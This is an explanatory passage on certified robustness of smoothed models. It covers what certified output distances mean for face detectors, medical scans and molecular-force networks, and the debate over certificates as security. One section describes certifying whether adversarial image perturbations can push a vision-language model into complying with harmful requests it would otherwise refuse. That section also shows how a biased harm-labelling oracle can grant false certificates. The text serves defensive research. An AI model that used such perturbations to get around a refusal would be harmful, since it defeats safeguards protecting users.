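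In this example, taking the median of each pixel separately limits each pixel's change to ε₁, but together these limits still allow the whole picture to move by 55ε₁, about as much as with the exact ball. To get much closer to the true movement, we need to know more about the base model than how far its outputs are from one center, such as the outputs' variance in each direction or the slope of the smoothed model. For classifiers, *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) similarly narrows the gap between certificates and attacks by using a limit on how steeply the model changes near the input.

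This limit can also be built into the network. *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration* (2026) presents denoisers designed so that two outputs are never farther apart than their inputs. This gives a bound of ε₁ for every perturbation, with a single run and no added noise. Under attack, their outputs moved much less than those of two ordinary denoisers, DnCNN and Restormer. Unlike center smoothing, this approach can't protect an existing network.

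## What a certified distance tells a user

A certified output distance of 0.2 limits how far a smoothed face detector's box can move, but the box may have started in the wrong place.

### From stability to accuracy

If we know the true answer y, the triangle inequality turns a certificate into a limit on the error under attack:

d(f̂(x′), y) ≤ d(f̂(x), y) + ε₂.

If the clean box is at distance 0.1 from the true face and the certified distance is 0.2, a perturbation within the input radius can move the box to at most 0.3 from the face, so the two still overlap by at least 70%. If the clean box is 0.9 away, no such perturbation can bring it closer than 0.7, so the certificate guarantees a wrong answer. LPIPS satisfies only a relaxed triangle inequality, so its upper limit is twice the sum of the clean error and ε₂.

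Users rarely know the correct answer for a new input, but they can measure the smoothed model's errors on test data. If the distance is a true metric, the average error under attack is at most the average clean error plus the average certified distance.

An attacker may have altered the input before the user certifies it. If the change was no larger than the input radius ε₁, the certificate for the altered input also covers the original. The output is then at most ε₂ from what the smoothed model would have returned for the original. If the change was larger, the certificate gives no bound on that distance.

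### Overlap and total variation

The overlap distance is the easiest of these to interpret because it doesn't depend on the size of the photograph. Any certified distance below 1 rules out an attack that makes the box disappear, since the distance between a box and no box is 1. A certified distance of 0.2, or 80% overlap, still allows a box 100 pixels tall to lose its bottom 20 pixels, which could cut off the person's chin.

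A user needs a scale to interpret a total variation distance, but a percentage of the maximum is misleading. The distance adds up changes along the edges in the difference between two images, so a large solid region of difference adds little to it. Only images whose difference flips from pixel to pixel come near the maximum.

A digit 1 drawn as a white bar 20 pixels tall and 2 pixels wide has an outline 44 pixels long, so erasing it gives a distance of 44. That is 3% of the 1,458 that Kumar and Goldstein give as the maximum for MNIST, yet a certified distance of 44 can't rule out an attack that leaves the image blank. Turning the left half of a black image white gives a distance of only 27. Distances between real pairs of images, such as two different digits from the test set, are a more informative comparison for a certificate than the maximum.

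### What an LPIPS value means

LPIPS compares the features that a neural network computes from two images, so its values have no direct visual meaning. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ₁-Distance Predicates* (2025) uses a rule of thumb that images are similar below 0.2 and clearly different above 0.3. Since the certified distance is 10R, it is below 0.2 only when R is below 0.02. *R-LPIPS* (2023) instead treats 0.5 as the point at which people can see a difference.

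The network behind LPIPS can also be fooled into assigning a large distance to two nearly identical images. The *R-LPIPS* experiments changed each pixel value by at most 0.05, which people can hardly see, and pushed the distance above 0.5 for nearly every photograph in a test set. This kind of mistake makes a certified distance larger than it needs to be.

The opposite mistake is worse for a user, because there could then be a large visible change despite a small certified distance. *E-LPIPS* (2019) uses a search to find pictures that look very different from an original but are within a small LPIPS distance of it. In its tests, the search moved pictures about five times as far in Euclidean distance under LPIPS as under a version that averages over random transformations of the images.

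Newer perceptual distances have the same weakness. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested several on judging which of two images is more like a third. DreamSim, which combines three large networks, agreed with people 96.2% of the time, but only 0.5% of the time when an attacker could change each pixel of the third image by up to 4/255. The best network trained to resist such attacks fell only from 95.0% to 87.2%. On the patches used to develop LPIPS, however, the same network fell from 74.7% to 29.2%. Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026), in *BiRQA*, report that many neural image-quality scores remain vulnerable. Under attack, the rank correlation between their score and human ratings was 0.60 to 0.84, compared with 0.30 to 0.57 before.

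These attacks edit an image freely, whereas an attacker facing a smoothed image generator can only reach pictures that the generator produces. That may make a misleading picture much harder to find, but the certificate doesn't rule one out.

Center smoothing could use a more robust distance instead of LPIPS. Croce and colleagues define one as the square root of 1 minus the cosine similarity. This distance obeys the ordinary triangle inequality, so the certificate would be 3R instead of 10R. Users would still need a scale to interpret its values.

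### A missing lesion

A distance computed over a whole picture can be small even when the one detail that matters has changed. Consider a grayscale scan of 256 by 256 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, and a lesion of 6 by 6 pixels that is 0.3 brighter than the tissue around it. An attack that erases the lesion could alter a diagnosis, but it changes only 36 pixels by 0.3 each, so the Euclidean distance is 0.3 × √36 = 1.8. Brightening the whole scan by 0.007, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital picture, is invisible and gives about the same distance.

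The certified distance rules out erasure of the lesion only if it is below 1.8, although two such scans can be up to 256 apart. Total variation is unaffected by the uniform brightening, but it is only 7.2 for the missing lesion, out of a maximum of about 130,000 by Kumar and Goldstein's formula.

Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, make a similar calculation for the scores researchers use to judge reconstructed scans. Erasing a small stroke of 100 cubic millimeters, about the volume of a ball 6 millimeters across, changes the peak signal-to-noise ratio by about 0.03 decibels, which is a 0.7% change in the mean squared error. The calculation shows that erasing a lesion can leave such scores almost unchanged, but not how often reconstruction networks erase one. Of the 263 studies in their review, only 18 recorded both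 such a score and an assessment by human readers on the same data.

Perceptual distances don't solve the problem. *HalluGen* (2025) compares images containing invented details with correct but slightly blurred ones, including brain scans. The images with invented details scored better on LPIPS and two older measures.

One remedy is to measure the distance separately in different parts of the image, as *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) proposes. Suppose we divide the scan into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, compute the root-mean-square change in each, and take the largest. The missing lesion now gives 0.11 if it lies inside one block, while the uniform brightening still gives 0.007. Overlapping blocks would keep a lesion from being split between blocks. The largest block value obeys the triangle inequality, so center smoothing can certify it without changing the algorithm.

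For a network that copies its input, this would raise the largest input radius at which the certificate rules out the erasure from about 0.003 to about 0.04. Both radii are tiny because the noise still spreads the outputs in every direction. Nobody appears to have tried center smoothing with a distance of this kind.

### Comparing the certificate with ordinary errors

A certified distance is easier to judge when compared with the errors the model makes without an attacker. Schuchardt and colleagues make this comparison for networks that predict the forces on a molecule's atoms. They measure both quantities as the length of the difference between two force vectors, averaged over the atoms.

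The main base model, DimeNet++, had average test errors between 0.19 and 0.74 kcal/mol/Å, depending on the molecule. With a noise level of 1 femtometer and perturbations of up to 2 femtometers, the average certified distances were 2 to 13 times smaller than these errors. If a certified distance is half the smoothed model's test error, a perturbation can raise the average error by at most 50%.

They repeated the experiment with two other networks.

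| Base model | Average test error, kcal/mol/Å | Average certified distance at 2 femtometers |
|---|---|---|
| SchNet | 0.51 to 1.89 | 0.04 to 0.12 |
| SphereNet | 0.45 to 1.40 | 0.35 to 1.61 |

SphereNet is more accurate than SchNet, but its certified distances are about as large as its errors. A user who cares about stability might prefer SchNet, but could not see the difference in stability from test errors alone.

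The input radius needs the same kind of comparison. A carbon-hydrogen bond is about 109,000 femtometers long, so these certificates cover movements of about one fifty-thousandth of that length. Schuchardt and colleagues say they mainly certify robustness to measurement errors and errors from earlier simulation steps, not to malicious changes. Certified distances grew roughly in proportion to the noise level, so with ten times the noise, DimeNet++'s certified distances would be about 0.8 to 5 times its test errors.

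Averaging over atoms can also hide a local change, as averaging over pixels does. Ethanol has nine atoms, and SchNet's average certificate for it was 0.04. A change of that size could occur if the force on one atom changed by 0.36 and the forces on the other eight stayed the same.

### Comparing it with a decision threshold

In many applications, the output matters only because of the action it leads to. A certificate is then good enough if no change within the certified distance would alter that action. LASSI applied this test by comparing the movement of an embedding to a classifier's certified radius.

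For example, a face detector is correct, by a common convention, if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. The detector therefore stays correct on a test photograph under every perturbation within the input radius if its clean error plus its certified distance is at most 0.5. The share of test photographs that meet this condition is a certified accuracy, like the one researchers report for classifiers, and is much easier to interpret than a median distance.

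A threshold of this kind is harder to find for medical images. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) notes that a clinically meaningful, reusable threshold is hard to choose for scores that cover a whole image.

It may be better to certify the measurement that a doctor uses. Suppose a program estimates a lesion's volume from each reconstructed scan, and treatment starts at 100 cubic millimeters. We can treat the reconstruction network and this program together as the base model, which then outputs a single number. If the smoothed volume is 160 cubic millimeters and the certified distance is 40, any perturbation within the input radius leaves the smoothed volume at 120 or more, so the decision can't change. The certified distance depends only on how much the estimated volume varies under noise, so harmless differences elsewhere in the picture no longer increase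 it. The certificate doesn't cover mistakes in the volume program itself.

### Certifying a property of the output

If the user's question has a yes/no answer, ordinary randomized smoothing for classifiers can certify that answer directly. Seferis and colleagues do this for vision-language models to determine whether an attacker can alter the image so that the model complies with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

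The method keeps the request fixed, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and collects the model's answers. A second language model, called the oracle, labels each answer harmful or harmless. If more than half the answers are harmless, the usual certified radius applies to the majority label. Two harmless answers get the same label even if their wording differs, so the method needs no distance between texts.

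The oracle sometimes mislabels answers. If it mislabels harmless and harmful answers at the same rate e, the share q that it labels harmless equals e + p(1 − 2e), where p is the share that is actually harmless. When q is above one half and e is below one half, p is at least q, so Seferis and colleagues conclude that q is a safe estimate of p even if e is unknown.

This conclusion fails if the mistakes are one-sided. Suppose two thirds of the answers are harmful, and the oracle labels 40% of those harmless but never labels a harmless answer harmful. It is wrong about only 27% of all answers, but it labels 60% of them harmless, so the system receives a certificate even though most of its answers are harmful. Without the assumption of equal error rates, the certificate covers only the oracle's majority label, and its value depends on how well the oracle detects harmful text.

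A test of the method on LLaVA 1.6, with Gemma 2 as the oracle and a noise level of 0.5, gave an average certified radius similar to those of image classifiers. For one of the requests shown in detail, the model gave mostly harmful answers under noise and received no certificate. With 100 noisy copies, certification took 2.8 seconds on four A100 graphics cards and gave about half the radius obtained with 10,000 copies.

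The certificate covers changes to the image but not to the text of the request. It also applies to the majority label of the noisy answers, not to the individual answer a user receives. If 90% of the noisy answers are harmless, a single run on a noisy image still has a 10% chance of producing a harmful one. A practical system would have to check the answer it returns or choose one that the oracle labeled harmless.

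The same approach could protect the lesion in the scan. If a lesion detector finds the lesion in at least 98% of the noisy reconstructions, it will still find it in most of them after any perturbation of up to about twice the noise level. Center smoothing could use the same noisy copies to choose the picture the doctor sees, but someone would still have to check that picture, because it might be one of the few reconstructions without the lesion.

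### Certificates and security

Cullen and colleagues, writing mainly about classifiers, argue that certificates may currently provide "more security theater than actual security". Papers often describe a classifier's certified radius as a distance to the nearest adversarial example, which assumes that the original label was correct. If an attacker has already changed the label, the nearest input with a different label may be the unaltered one. They warn that users who take a certificate as proof that nobody has attacked an input may neglect other protections.

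A radius means little without context, because every other image in a collection may lie within a distance of 2, or none may. An attacker may also use a different measure of change from the one in the certificate. For example, a change too slight to see in any one pixel can exceed a Euclidean radius if it affects every pixel.

Certificates can help an attacker by showing where a search for adversarial examples would be wasted. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

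They consider two objections. The first is that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement. They reply that calling it a guarantee can make people complacent, so the overall effect may be harmful. The second is that certificates are research tools for specialists, who understand their limits. They reply that other people will also rely on these systems and may overestimate what a certificate covers.

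The first reply depends on how people behave, and Cullen and colleagues do not measure whether certificates make users careless. Their mathematical point is stronger, but it leaves a useful guarantee. They accept that the label will not change if an attacker is known to stay within the certified radius. Under the same condition, center smoothing guarantees that the attacker can move the output by at most ε₂, even when the user sees only the altered input.

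The dispute is therefore largely about whether anyone can know how large a perturbation will be. An engineer can often calculate the maximum rounding error in a simulation. But an attacker who can alter an image file has no reason to stop at the input radius, unless a larger change would be noticed or something else in the system prevents it.
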